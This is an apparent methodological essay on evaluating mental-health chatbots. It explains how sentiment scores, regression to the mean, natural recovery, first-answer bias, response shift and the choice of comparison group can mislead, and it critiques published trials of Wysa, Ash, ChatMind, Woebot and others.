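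Here "first" and "last" are the sentiment scores of the first and last messages, and "middle" is the average score of the messages in between. This version makes identical predictions, so the data fit equally well with the simpler explanation that people who write more positive messages, especially at the end, tend to be happier. To test the role of expectations, researchers would have to measure or change them, for example by telling some people beforehand that most users find the conversation uplifting.

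### Positive words without positive feelings

The sentiment of people's messages isn't a substitute for asking them how they feel, because people adapt their language to whoever they are talking to. In one experiment in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026), 89 people chatted with two versions of a chatbot in random order, one that wrote like an anxious person and one that wrote like a calm person. They sent more negative messages to the anxious version (d = 0.50) and fewer positive ones (d = 0.29).

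Because the order was random, the chatbot's persona probably caused the difference. But the researchers didn't measure mood after each conversation, so people may have become gloomier or may only have written things like "That sounds awful" in reply to the chatbot's worries. An extroverted and an introverted version produced no significant difference in users' sentiment. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* found that each side's sentiment predicted the other's next message about equally well, which could mean that user and chatbot influenced each other or only that both were following the same change of subject.

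Changing the subject can raise sentiment scores on its own. If the student had asked for a pasta recipe after her second message, her scores would have risen to about 5, but she might still have been dreading the call to her parents.

Readers also often misjudge what a writer felt. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to label the emotions in their own social media posts, then had other people and several language models label the same posts. Cohen's kappa for agreement with the writers' own labels ranged from 0 (no better than chance) to 0.45, depending on the emotion. The models did somewhat better than the human readers on most emotions.

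A model can match human readers almost perfectly and still be a poor measure of mood. In *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* (Hur, Heffner and colleagues, 2024), people wrote about their past two weeks. ChatGPT's sentiment scores correlated 0.96 with those of human raters, but the human scores correlated only 0.40 and 0.25 with the writers' current mood in two studies. However, people who wrote more negatively tended to have more depressive symptoms three weeks later than their initial symptoms would have predicted. Sentiment scores based on word counts did not predict this change.

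In the trial by Ye and colleagues, the purpose-built system had a clear advantage over the general-purpose chatbot in message sentiment (d = 0.99). Self-reported mood also rose more with the purpose-built system (d = 0.49), but with only 27 people in the comparison, this advantage was uncertain (95% confidence interval about −0.3 to 1.3). The interval includes the effect on sentiment, so the two results may be consistent.

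The sentiment result is also hard to interpret. Conversations with the purpose-built system were longer, with a median of seven user messages against three, so students had more time to get from a complaint to a polite ending. They also did practice exercises in which a calm answer may simply have been the correct one.

### Checking text scores against self-report

To test whether sentiment tracks mood in a particular study, the team needs mood ratings from the same people just before and after the conversation. It can then check whether people whose messages became more positive also reported more improvement. If the two changes correlate at 0.3, the change in sentiment accounts for only 9% of the variation in reported change. Some of the remaining variation will be noise in the ratings, but sentiment still couldn't replace them. The team should run this test separately for each chatbot,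 because users might thank one more than another without feeling any better.

With repeated sessions, researchers can also check whether a person's mood is better on days when their language is more positive than usual, which is the more relevant test for measuring change. Jeong and colleagues made a similar comparison with 279 call centre workers, who recorded short spoken accounts of their day and rated their stress from 0 to 10 for 15 days. A language model scored the transcripts. When the negative emotion in a worker's account was one standard deviation above that worker's usual level, reported stress was 0.68 points higher. Adding the model's scores to background information such as age and personality raised the explained variation in daily stress from 13% to 30%, while word counts raised it only to 17%.

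These results are encouraging, but most of the prompts asked the workers to describe their stress. People talking to a chatbot about a quarrel or an exam may not mention how they feel. A simple solution is to ask participants to write a few sentences about their current feelings before and after the conversation, and score those instead. The chatbot's tone and the polite ending then affect the scores much less.

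Human raters are a useful second check, provided they don't know which message came first. Ye and colleagues shuffled the first and last messages from 34 conversations and hid which system each student had used. The software and the raters agreed on the direction of change in 82% of the conversations. This supports using the software to assess the emotion expressed in text, but doesn't show whether the students' moods changed. Agreement can also be weakest for the emotions most important to a mental health study. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), a model's agreement with trained raters averaged 0.74 across nine emotions but was lowest for depression, at 0.66.

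### Behaviour and the body

Usage logs can show how often people came back, how much they wrote and whether they chose to end a conversation or carry on, without relying on their memory or politeness. But the reasons for this behaviour aren't in the logs, since someone may return because the chatbot helps or because they are getting worse.

The number of messages people send can be a misleading measure of engagement. In the trial by Ye and colleagues, students sent an average of 118 messages to the purpose-built system and 46 to the general-purpose chatbot. But those using the purpose-built system wrote only 20% more text, because their messages were about half as long. Behaviour outside the app, such as whether someone made a phone call they had been avoiding, is harder to record but often closer to what the chatbot is meant to achieve.

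Physiological measures include heart rate, sweating and sleep. People can't easily change these to please a researcher, and wearable devices can record them all day. Heart rate and sweating mainly reflect arousal, so they may help confirm that a breathing exercise calmed someone, but they can't distinguish excitement from fear. Typing, talking, coffee and a walk to the laboratory also affect both. In a single-session study, participants should therefore sit quietly for a few minutes before each measurement.

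Over longer periods, physiological measures may be only weakly related to what people write. *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (2026) compared students' short written concerns with data from wearables. In weeks when students' language suggested emotional exhaustion, they tended to sleep less efficiently and have less variation in the time between heartbeats, which is often a sign of stress. But the text scores explained at most an additional 3.7% of the variation in the health measures. The texts had a median length of three words, so longer ones might explain more.

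## Why scores improve without treatment

Suppose a team recruits people with high depression scores and gives them a chatbot for a month, and their average PHQ-9 score falls from 15 to 12.3. Scores can fall this much in people who receive no treatment. A study that measures a single group before and after can't separate the chatbot's effect from other causes of improvement, though each cause tends to produce its own pattern in the data.

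### Regression to the mean

A person's score varies from one occasion to the next, partly because of measurement error and partly because everyone has better and worse weeks. A team that selects people with high scores will therefore pick many who are having an unusually bad week, and most of them will score lower next time, an effect called regression to the mean.

*A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes* (Troy, 2020) illustrates regression to the mean with an invented quality-of-life scale. A million people have a true score of 50 and 10,000 have a true score of 60. On any given day, 1% of people score 10 points too high and 1% score 10 points too low. About 10,000 people with a true score of 50 will therefore score 60, along with about 9,800 people whose true score is 60. When everyone who scored 60 takes the test again, their average will be about 55, although nobody's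 true score has changed.

The size of the effect follows from the regression line, which predicts people's second scores (y) from their first scores (x). If we measure both in standard deviations (s) from their means (m), the line is

(y − m_y) / s_y = r (x − m_x) / s_x

where r is the test-retest correlation, meaning the correlation between the two sets of scores. If nothing has changed in the population, the two measurements have the same mean and the same standard deviation, so the standard deviations cancel out:

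expected follow-up = m + r(x − m)

Subtracting the expected follow-up score from x gives an expected fall of (1 − r)(x − m). If the population mean m is 6, the first score x is 15 and the correlation r is 0.7, the expected follow-up score is 6 + 0.7 × 9 = 12.3. That is a fall of 2.7 points without treatment, which accounts for the whole improvement in the example above.

The expected fall depends heavily on m, which should be the average for the population the participants come from. If they come from a clinic where the average is 10, the expected fall is only 1.5 points. A lower correlation between first and second scores makes the fall larger. In the PANAS data from Watson and colleagues, momentary negative affect had a mean of 14.8 and a correlation of 0.45 over eight weeks, so the expected final score for someone who started at 25 is about 19.4.

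Many studies admit only people who score above a cut-off. For these studies, Troy gives the average expected fall as cs(1 − r), where s is the standard deviation of scores, r is the correlation between first and second scores, and c is how many standard deviations the selected group's average lies above the population mean. Suppose PHQ-9 scores have a mean of 6, a standard deviation of 5 and a correlation of 0.7, and the study requires a score of at least 10. If the scores follow a bell curve, which real PHQ-9 scores do only roughly, c is 1.37. The people who qualify will average 12.8 at first and 10.8 the next time.

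The cut-off also narrows the spread of starting scores, from a standard deviation of 5 to about 2.4. A team that divides the 2-point fall by this smaller number will report an effect size of 0.87, which is "large" by the usual labels, even though the treatment does nothing.

*Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* reports that in the control group of a health coaching study, the 34 people with the lowest physical health scores improved from an average score of 36.7 to 44.9 without any coaching. The formula for regression to the mean predicts a rise of only about 4.2 points, so something else probably contributed, such as recovery from illness. The formula gives only a rough estimate of regression, and untreated people can improve by more than it predicts.

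Regression to the mean makes the worst initial scores improve most, while the best get slightly worse. A team can easily misread this as evidence that its chatbot works best for severe cases. Most of the change also happens between the score used to select participants and the next one, after which scores level off.

### Natural recovery

Depression often lifts by itself. *Outcomes from a pilot psychological therapies service for UK military veterans* cites estimates that 23% of untreated cases remit within three months and 32% within six. A four-week study of 100 depressed people would therefore probably include several who recovered for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

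*Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* (Tong, Ho and colleagues, 2023) pooled the control groups from 107 trials of digital treatments, with 11,803 people in total. Depression fell by 0.36 standard deviations within eight weeks, by 0.55 within 9 to 24 weeks and by 0.81 within 25 to 48 weeks. Regression to the mean should mostly be over by the second measurement, so the continuing improvement suggests many people were really recovering.

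Not all of this recovery was natural, because some control groups received their usual care. In the trials that reported antidepressant use, about 45% of participants were taking them. The results for different periods also came from different trials. Waitlist groups improved less, by 0.29 in the short term.

Scores can also improve without treatment within a single session, because people often turn to a chatbot when they are upset, and strong feelings tend to fade. A student who has just failed an exam may feel better 20 minutes later whether or not she uses a chatbot.

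Natural recovery usually appears as gradual improvement over several measurements. If researchers have scores from before participants started using the chatbot, the improvement may already be visible there.

### Higher distress the first time people answer

People tend to report more distress the first time they fill in a questionnaire than they do later. For decades, researchers couldn't tell whether this drop reflected a real improvement or a change in how people answered. In *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports*, Shrout, Stadler and colleagues tested this by having students and law graduates start the same surveys on randomly chosen dates, so that they could compare newcomers with people who had started earlier and were answering on the same day.

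In one of four experiments, law graduates who first answered a week after their bar exam reported much more morning anxiety than graduates who had been keeping a diary for weeks (d = 0.84), although both groups had had the same time to recover. Only a few dozen people started this late, so the exact figure is uncertain. The median difference across all measures was smaller, ranging from 0.16 to 0.34 in the first three experiments.

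In *Bias in Self-Reports* (2023), Anvari, Efendic and colleagues repeated the test online in three experiments with 5,285 people. In the first, one group answered on two consecutive days and another only on the second day. That day, people answering for the first time scored higher than those answering again on anxiety (d = 0.33) and PANAS negative affect (d = 0.26, or 2 points on the usual total of 10 to 50). They also reported slightly more positive affect (d = 0.13).

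The effect typically appears as a drop between the first and second measurements, and it is clearer for distress than for positive feelings. Unlike regression to the mean, it can occur in people who weren't selected for high scores. Its cause is still unclear, and Anvari and colleagues mention a diary study of more than 1,200 women that found no sign of it. But a fall in distress of about a quarter of a standard deviation after one questionnaire is common enough that researchers running a one-group study should expect it.

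A randomised comparison group largely solves the problem, because both groups answer for the first time on the same day. *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data* warns that some distortion may remain, because first answers can differ from later ones in spread as well as average.

### A changed standard

People may also start to judge themselves by a different standard, which researchers call response shift. Carlier, van Eeden and colleagues (2019) explain in *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* that treatment can change what patients understand by a question, how important it seems to them, or what they count as a high or low score.

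A student might rate her anxiety at 7 out of 10, then rate the same anxiety at 5 after a chatbot describes panic attacks and she realises she has never had one. This change in how a person uses the scale, called response shift, can also hide a benefit. If a chatbot teaches someone to notice tension in her body, she may rate her anxiety higher than before even though she is calmer.

The problem seems fairly small on standard symptom scales. Rosenström, Ritola and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement Invariant but Non-Normal Treatment Responses in Guided Internet Psychotherapies*, studied 2,218 patients with anxiety and 3,922 with depression. They found that the GAD-7 and the Beck Depression Inventory measured symptoms in much the same way throughout treatment, so total scores from different weeks were comparable.

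Other studies have found some shifts. *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions* reanalysed a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for people with diabetes and found no overall response shift. But questions about depressed mood became less important to the total score in both the therapy and control groups, so even people without the treatment can change how they answer. *Concordance between self- and clinician ratings of depression during inpatient treatment* found that the relationships between questions changed early in treatment, in both the teenagers' self-ratings and the clinicians' ratings. Clinicians' ratings are therefore not always a fixed standard for checking self-reports.

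To look for response shift, researchers test whether answers to individual questions relate to one another in the same way at the start and end of a study. This takes a large sample. A small study can instead record a behaviour, such as how often a student skips class. If her anxiety score halves but she skips just as many classes, her standard for rating anxiety may have changed more than her anxiety.

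### Events outside the study

Scores can improve because exams end, the weather improves or people start other treatments. In the second experiment by Shrout and colleagues, students' morning anxiety fell by one standard deviation from the day before an exam to the day after it. A chatbot that students used during that time would have seemed very effective. If they had also been answering the questions for the first time on the day before the exam, the apparent benefit would have been about 1.56 standard deviations.

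An outside event that improves scores usually affects everyone on the same calendar date, however long each person has been using the chatbot. Such an event is therefore easier to detect if people join the study at different times. Some events, such as starting therapy, happen on a different date for each person, so the research team has to ask participants about them.

### Two trials in which the comparison group improved too

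*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* (Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the Wysa app with 76 patients waiting for talking therapy from the National Health Service in London. The researchers randomly assigned two thirds of them to receive the app and the rest to go without it, and lost 30 people before the final measurement at 12 weeks.

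| Average score | Start | 12 weeks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9, with Wysa (30 people) | 11.9 | 9.28 | 2.62 |
| PHQ-9, without Wysa (16 people) | 11.0 | 8.41 | 2.59 |
| GAD-7, with Wysa | 11.3 | 8.98 | 2.32 |
| GAD-7, without Wysa | 11.9 | 8.19 | 3.71 |

If the study had included only the 30 people with the app, it would have found a fall in depression of about half a standard deviation. The fall would have been statistically significant (p of about 0.02), assuming that people's two scores correlated at 0.5. The team could have concluded that Wysa relieves depression in people who are waiting for therapy. But people without the app improved by almost exactly the same amount, and 12 of the 30 people with the app never used it.

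Therapy may explain much of the improvement in both groups, alongside natural recovery and regression to the mean. Many patients didn't wait long for therapy, and both groups averaged nearly six sessions during the trial.

The trial also doesn't show that Wysa is useless. The researchers planned to recruit 480 people, enough to detect a difference of 2 points, but the analysis included only 46. The adjusted difference was 0.28 points in favour of going without the app, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 points in favour of Wysa to 3.4 points against it.

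In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, Tong, Wong and colleagues (2025) randomised 285 adults in Hong Kong to a chatbot group or a waitlist. Over ten days, the chatbot group received ten short scripted chatbots on topics such as anger, stress and loneliness. The researchers measured everyone at the start, after ten days and at a follow-up, which they describe as one month but scheduled for day 21.

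By the follow-up, well-being had risen by 0.70 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the chatbot group (d = 0.51, p < 0.001) and by 0.53 points in the waitlist group. The two groups' well-being did not differ significantly either after ten days or at the follow-up. In a study without a waitlist group, the chatbot group's rise would have looked like a clear success.

Tong and colleagues' waitlist group gave higher ratings to both good and bad experiences, so the way they used the scale may have changed more than their well-being did. On the same questionnaire, their loneliness rose by 1.04 points and their negative emotion by 0.37, while their PHQ-9 scores hardly changed. Tong and colleagues suggest that people on the waitlist may have found other apps or websites to help them, but that doesn't fit these results very well.

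The trial also shows how dropout can create a false improvement. At follow-up, 38 of the 140 people in the chatbot group were missing, compared with 13 of the 145 on the waitlist. Across both groups, people who dropped out had an average starting PHQ-9 score of 9.57, compared with 7.03 for those who stayed. The raw average in the chatbot group fell by 0.95 points, but the estimated fall was only 0.50 points in a statistical model that accounted for the missing people.

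### The Ash studies

Two studies without a comparison group followed users of Ash, Slingshot AI's language-model chatbot for mental health support. One of them, *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), followed 305 adults for ten weeks and found large improvements in depression (d = 0.93) and anxiety (d = 0.79).

Everyone in this study had scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7 at the start. In the invented example above, a cut-off of 10 produced an effect size of 0.87 through regression to the mean alone. Regression probably contributed less here, though still perhaps substantially, because people could qualify on either scale and those who responded to the adverts may already have been more distressed than average.

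Hull and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out spontaneous recovery or placebo effects, but they argue that the improvement exceeds outside benchmarks, including a placebo effect of 0.28 for digital treatments. The size of the gap depends heavily on the benchmark, however. The control groups in the 2023 meta-analysis improved by 0.55 over 9 to 24 weeks, more than half of the improvement with Ash. The remaining gap could reflect a real benefit, but participants differ in too many ways between studies for the comparison to establish one.

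The second study, *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026), covered 1,284 people who joined between January and June 2026. After four weeks, average life satisfaction had risen from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10 and sleep quality from 4.38 to 5.02. Users were also more satisfied with their relationships and left home on slightly more days per week (5.10, up from 4.83). These changes were small (d between 0.14 and 0.26). Agreement with the statement "I have special abilities that others do not" did not increase, which is mildly reassuring given the worry that chatbots inflate people's view of themselves.

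Regression to the mean could account for the entire gain in life satisfaction. Starting scores explained 28.1% of the variation in scores at week four, which implies a correlation of about 0.53. Users averaged 4.96 at the start, and the international average cited in the paper is 6.7, so the expected follow-up score is 6.7 + 0.53 × (4.96 − 6.7), or about 5.8. The actual follow-up average was lower, at 5.46. The estimate could be too high, because Ash users' long-run average may be below the international one, but even a long-run average of 6.0 would be enough to explain the gain. The extra days out of the house might partly reflect the arrival of spring.

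Van Swearingen and colleagues say the changes can't be attributed to Ash and may reflect regression to the mean or natural recovery. They also note that they measured each outcome with a single question and included only people who completed the week-four survey, who used the app more than typical users did. All four authors report employment, payment or funding from Slingshot AI.

The study also found that people who used Ash on more days had better outcomes at week four than others with the same starting score. Ten extra active days were associated with a life satisfaction score about 0.27 points higher. Active days explained only about 1% of the remaining variation in life satisfaction, and the number of messages people sent didn't predict any of the four measures of daily functioning. The paper suggests encouraging people to return regularly. However, the amount of use can be a misleading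 predictor because people whose lives are already improving may find it easier to keep up a daily habit.

### Making a one-group study stronger

A one-group study is a reasonable way to find out whether people can use a chatbot, whether they come back to it and what goes wrong. It also shows how much scores vary, which helps in planning a larger trial. Troy argues that researchers shouldn't use improvements in such studies to choose treatments, or even to decide whether to continue the research. A lack of improvement is more informative, because most of the biases described here make distress scores fall. If scores don't fall despite these biases, the chatbot probably isn't helping much.

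The easiest way to strengthen the design is to measure people two or three times before they start using the chatbot. The team can use the first score to decide who is eligible and the second as the starting point for measuring change. In the example at the beginning, the average would fall from 15 to 12.3 before anyone had opened the chatbot, and the team would need another explanation for any further fall. Repeated measurement also removes much of the extra distress people report the first time they answer. Shrout and colleagues similarly suggest dropping the first observation or letting people practise with the questionnaire.

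Selecting people by their average over several measurements also reduces regression to the mean. If three scores correlate with one another at 0.7 and a person averages 15 across them, regression should lower the next score by 1.1 points, compared with 2.7 after a single score of 15. Several early scores can also show whether people were already getting better.

Repeated measurements alone can't rule out that scores improved because of an event that happened just as people started using the chatbot. A team can rule this out by randomly assigning half of the participants to start later and measuring everyone from the beginning. Suppose students rate their distress from 0 to 10 each week, and exams end between weeks 2 and 3. Half of the students get the chatbot just after the week 2 rating, and the other half get it just after the week 4 rating.

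| Cause of the fall | Start | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Early | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Chatbot | Late | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| End of exams | Early | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| End of exams | Late | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The early starters' scores are identical in both cases, so only the late starters' scores can distinguish the chatbot's effect from that of the end of exams. If the late starters' distress falls only after they get the chatbot, the end of exams doesn't explain the drop. Until then they are effectively on a waitlist, and waiting may itself affect how they feel.

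## Choosing a control group or a comparison chatbot

Regression to the mean, natural recovery and the end of exams affect all randomised groups alike, so a comparison group keeps researchers from attributing the resulting changes to the chatbot. But people who get a chatbot also get attention, advice, something to do and a reason to hope. What the comparison group gets determines whether a trial can separate the effects of these from the effect of the conversation.

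Suppose a team randomly assigns people with mild depression to four groups for a month. Average PHQ-9 scores fall by 1 point on a waitlist, by 2 among people who only fill in questionnaires, by 3 with a self-help booklet and by 4 with the chatbot. The chatbot's advantage is then 3 points over the waitlist, 2 over questionnaires alone and 1 over the booklet. All three figures are correct, but only the last shows whether the chatbot is better than a booklet.

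### What each comparison rules out

| Comparison condition | What it rules out as the reason for a better result with the chatbot | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment only (questionnaires and nothing else) | Regression to the mean, recovery, outside events, repeated questionnaires | Getting any help at all |
| Waitlist | The same | Getting any help at all, or a bad effect of waiting on the other group |
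| Reading material | Sensible advice, if people read it | More time spent, or the back-and-forth of a conversation |
| Journaling | Putting feelings into words | The replies and any advice in them |
| Unrelated task of equal length | Screen time, a daily routine, reminders | Advice, talking about oneself, expecting to feel better |
| Scripted chatbot with the same exercises | The exercises and the chat format | Replies composed for each user |
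| General-purpose chatbot | Free conversation with a language model | The therapeutic design |

The table runs roughly from weak comparisons to demanding ones, but an unrelated task and a booklet match the chatbot in different ways. An unrelated task can take exactly as long as the chatbot sessions but, unlike a booklet, offers no advice. Details within each row also matter. Heffner and colleagues compared about five minutes of chatting with about one minute of journaling, so the extra time could have affected the results.

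The best comparison is usually whatever people would otherwise do. A clinic that has a long waiting list and nothing to offer people while they wait can reasonably compare a chatbot with no support. A company that wants people to pay for a purpose-built chatbot should compare it with a free general-purpose one, because many of its customers would otherwise use that.

Demanding comparisons need larger trials because the differences between groups are smaller. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of d, a trial needs about 16/d² people per group, which is 100 people for an effect of 0.4 and 400 for an effect of 0.2. If the team can afford it, a third group that gets nothing is very useful, because without one, if people improve equally with two chatbots, the team can't tell whether both helped or neither did.

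### Does a waitlist make the treatment look better?

Someone who joins a trial of a mental health chatbot probably wants help. If the researchers tell her she will get the chatbot in six weeks, she may put off calling a counsellor or taking up running. She may also be disappointed, and she has little reason to expect to feel better before then. Any of these could leave her worse off than if she had never joined, which would widen the gap between the groups even though the chatbot was no more effective.

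People in the chatbot group may improve for reasons unrelated to what the chatbot says. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, list attention, hope, novelty, expectancy and increased monitoring as possible parts of any effect measured against a waitlist. Comparison with an assessment-only group doesn't rule out most of these either, but only a waitlist may harm participants by making them wait.

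Some psychotherapy researchers have called the waitlist a nocebo, meaning something that makes people worse because of what they expect. Their evidence was indirect: people on waitlists did worse than people in other trials who were neither treated nor promised treatment. The 2023 meta-analysis of control groups in digital trials is consistent with this, since waitlist groups improved less than control groups in general, though usual care may have helped some of the non-waitlist groups. The waitlist group's decline in the Flourish trial also fits, but the stress of the academic term could explain it equally well.

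*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* grouped ten trials by comparison condition. Chatbots reduced depression by 0.53 standard deviations more than a book did, 0.19 more than a waitlist and 0.09 more than usual care. These results don't fit a simple version of the argument that waitlist comparisons make chatbots look more effective, because the waitlist figure should then have been larger than the book figure.

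This is weak evidence against the argument because the trials differed in more than their comparison groups. Four of the five trials that used books as the comparison tested students and other young adults, and these appear to be the four trials in the review's "young people" category, where the effect was 0.58. The review therefore can't separate the effect of the comparison from the effect of age. The waitlist figure also depends heavily on one large trial in Malawi that found almost no benefit (0.07). Judging by the published intervals, that trial carries about 60% of the weight, and the other two waitlist trials average about 0.37.

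A direct test would randomly assign people to a waitlist or to a group that fills in the same questionnaires but is promised nothing later. Without such tests, nobody can say how much to subtract from an effect measured against a waitlist.

Waitlists also have advantages. Everyone eventually gets the chatbot, which makes recruitment easier and seems fairer. In a service where people already wait for care, a waitlist also shows the effect of offering the chatbot now rather than later. Therabot's makers used a waitlist in their 2025 trial. Citing a waitlist result as evidence that a chatbot's particular method works is misleading.

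### ChatMind, ChatGPT or neither

Kuta and colleagues compared ChatMind, a therapy chatbot, with a general-purpose chatbot and with no intervention. ChatMind uses a language model to deliver solution-focused brief therapy, in which the client describes a problem and looks for a small step that would help. The researchers recruited English-speaking adults who were not in psychiatric treatment, through advertisements, emails and notifications in a well-being app from ChatMind's parent company. The analysis included 147 people with an average age of 38.

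For three weeks, 44 people were to have three ChatMind sessions a week, some lasting about 10 minutes and some about 30. Another 60 were to talk to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, as if it were an AI therapist, three times a week for at least 10 minutes. The remaining 43 only filled in the questionnaires at the start and end.

The effect sizes below compare how much the groups changed. For the first three scales, a negative number means symptoms fell more in the group named first. For the WHO-5, a positive number means well-being rose more in that group. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

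| Scale | ChatMind and assessment only | ChatGPT and assessment only | ChatMind and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 (depression) | −0.47 (−0.84 to −0.11) | −0.44 (−0.82 to −0.06) | −0.03 (−0.46 to 0.39) |
| ODSIS (depression) | −0.25 (−0.66 to 0.15) | −0.12 (−0.50 to 0.26) | −0.13 (−0.51 to 0.25) |
| GAD-7 (anxiety) | −0.37 (−0.83 to 0.08) | −0.27 (−0.70 to 0.16) | −0.11 (−0.54 to 0.32) |
| WHO-5 (well-being) | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.51) | 0.20 (−0.17 to 0.56) | −0.07 (−0.44 to 0.29) |

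Compared with assessment only, ChatMind reduced PHQ-9 depression scores by 2.67 points and ChatGPT by 2.47. No other difference in the table is statistically significant, although most of the estimates favour the chatbots over assessment only.

The depression result is less certain than it appears. After correcting for testing eight hypotheses, Kuta and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.046 for ChatMind, but they used one-tailed tests. Two-tailed tests would have roughly doubled it to 0.09. Their comparison of ChatGPT with the assessment-only group was unplanned, and they did not correct its p-value of 0.02 for multiple tests.

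The group without a chatbot also resembled a waitlist, because its members got access to ChatMind after the three weeks, and that access was the only reward for taking part. The group's PHQ-9 scores rose by an estimated 0.64 points, which accounts for about a quarter of ChatMind's advantage. The rise could easily be due to chance, but it could also reflect disappointment among people who had hoped to try the app.

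Many participants did not use the chatbots as planned or did not finish the study. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. These figures aren't fully comparable because the researchers tracked ChatMind sessions through a code but relied on participants to confirm their ChatGPT sessions each week. According to the paper's text, 60% to 65% of each group completed the final survey, but a table in the paper lists more dropouts, especially from ChatMind.

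It is also unclear when people left. According to the abstract, 185 people were randomly assigned to groups, and 147 of them then completed the first questionnaire. According to the methods section, the 147 people had already completed it when they were assigned. If the abstract is right, 38 people left after learning which group they were in, and the remaining groups may have differed from the start. They did differ significantly in education, which the analysis took into account.

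### Why "no difference" doesn't mean "equal"

The ChatMind trial leaves it unclear whether a therapy chatbot is better than ChatGPT. The estimated difference on the PHQ-9 was 0.19 points, with a confidence interval from 2.59 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.20 points in ChatGPT's. Either chatbot could therefore have an advantage over the other nearly as large as the benefit both seemed to have over no chatbot.

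The researchers planned the trial to detect an effect of 1.24, which would be an extraordinarily large difference between two chatbots. If ChatMind were really better by 0.2, a trial with an interval as wide as this one would detect the difference only about 15% of the time. The other 85% of such trials would show no significant difference, and a reader who took this to mean that the chatbots were equal would be wrong.

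To show that two chatbots are about equally good, a team must first decide how large a difference would matter, then show that the true difference is probably smaller. If the team chooses 1 point on the PHQ-9, the whole confidence interval must lie between −1 and 1. The interval in the ChatMind trial extends about 2.4 points either side of its centre. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so narrowing this one to 1 point either side would take at least nearly six times as many people (2.4²).

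A null result can also come from how people used the chatbots. Someone who opens ChatMind only twice experiences little of its therapeutic design, so the trial tests the effect of offering each chatbot more than the effect of using it. When Kuta and colleagues looked only at people who had followed the instructions, ChatGPT did slightly better on both depression scales, but the difference was again not significant. That comparison is harder to trust because the people who complete nine ChatMind sessions may differ from those who complete nine conversations with ChatGPT.

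### Books, scripts and word games

In the 2017 trial of Woebot, students in the comparison group received an e-book about depression from the US National Institute of Mental Health. After two weeks, depression was lower in the Woebot group, but the groups did not differ significantly in anxiety or in positive or negative affect on the PANAS. The trial, often cited as early evidence that chatbots work, supports that claim for only one of these four outcomes. The e-book also controls for the effect of good advice only if students read it.

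In a trial of the therapy app Limbic Care, the app's developers randomly assigned 540 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety to use either the app, which has a language-model chatbot, or a PDF workbook with the same lessons and exercises. Over six weeks, people opened the app 9.6 times on average and the workbook 3.9 times. They spent 61 minutes in the app and 16 minutes with the workbook.

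The extra use brought no detectable additional improvement. PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.97 points with the app and 2.81 with the workbook, and GAD-7 scores fell by 2.70 and 3.46 respectively. The trial was large enough for this null result to be informative, since the published slopes and p-values suggest that any difference between the groups' improvement over six weeks was probably less than 1 point on either scale. Participants had to score above a cut-off to qualify, so regression to the mean could explain much of the improvement in both groups.

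The developers found that anxiety improved more in people who used the app's personalised "guided sessions" more often. But only 30% of app users completed even one session. Because these users chose to do the sessions, they may have differed from the others in motivation or free time. Randomly giving half of the app users access to guided sessions would show whether the sessions help.

*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (2025) tested what generated replies add by comparing two versions of Woebot with the same features. One used a language model for parts of the conversation, and the other followed a script. For two weeks, 81 adults used the generative version and 79 used the scripted one.

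| Measure | Generative | Scripted |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (8–32) | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with the chatbot (1–5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Days of use | 10 | 9 |
| Users' problems understood correctly, according to the users | 98% | 69% |

The generative version understood people better, but they didn't like it more. The trial did not measure symptoms as an outcome, so it can't show whether better understanding helped anyone. The trial also used a language model that is now several generations old and kept it within narrow limits.

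Unusually, participants in the trial did not know which version they had. At the end, 66% of the generative group guessed correctly, but only 34% of the scripted group did. If there were only two possible answers, 66% of the scripted group also guessed that they had the generative version, so the guesses were unrelated to which version participants had used. Researchers can hardly ever keep participants from knowing their group when the comparison is a book or a waitlist.

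*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared a chatbot with an activity that involved no conversation. It randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. In both tasks, people were alone and typed words on a device. Both platforms offered something new each day, small rewards and advertisements for a subscription. Everyone had the same interviews, reminders and bonus payments, and uploaded screenshots to prove they had done the task. In both groups, the people who finished the study (155 in total) did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week. The comparison therefore rules out time spent and attention from the researchers as explanations for any difference between the groups.

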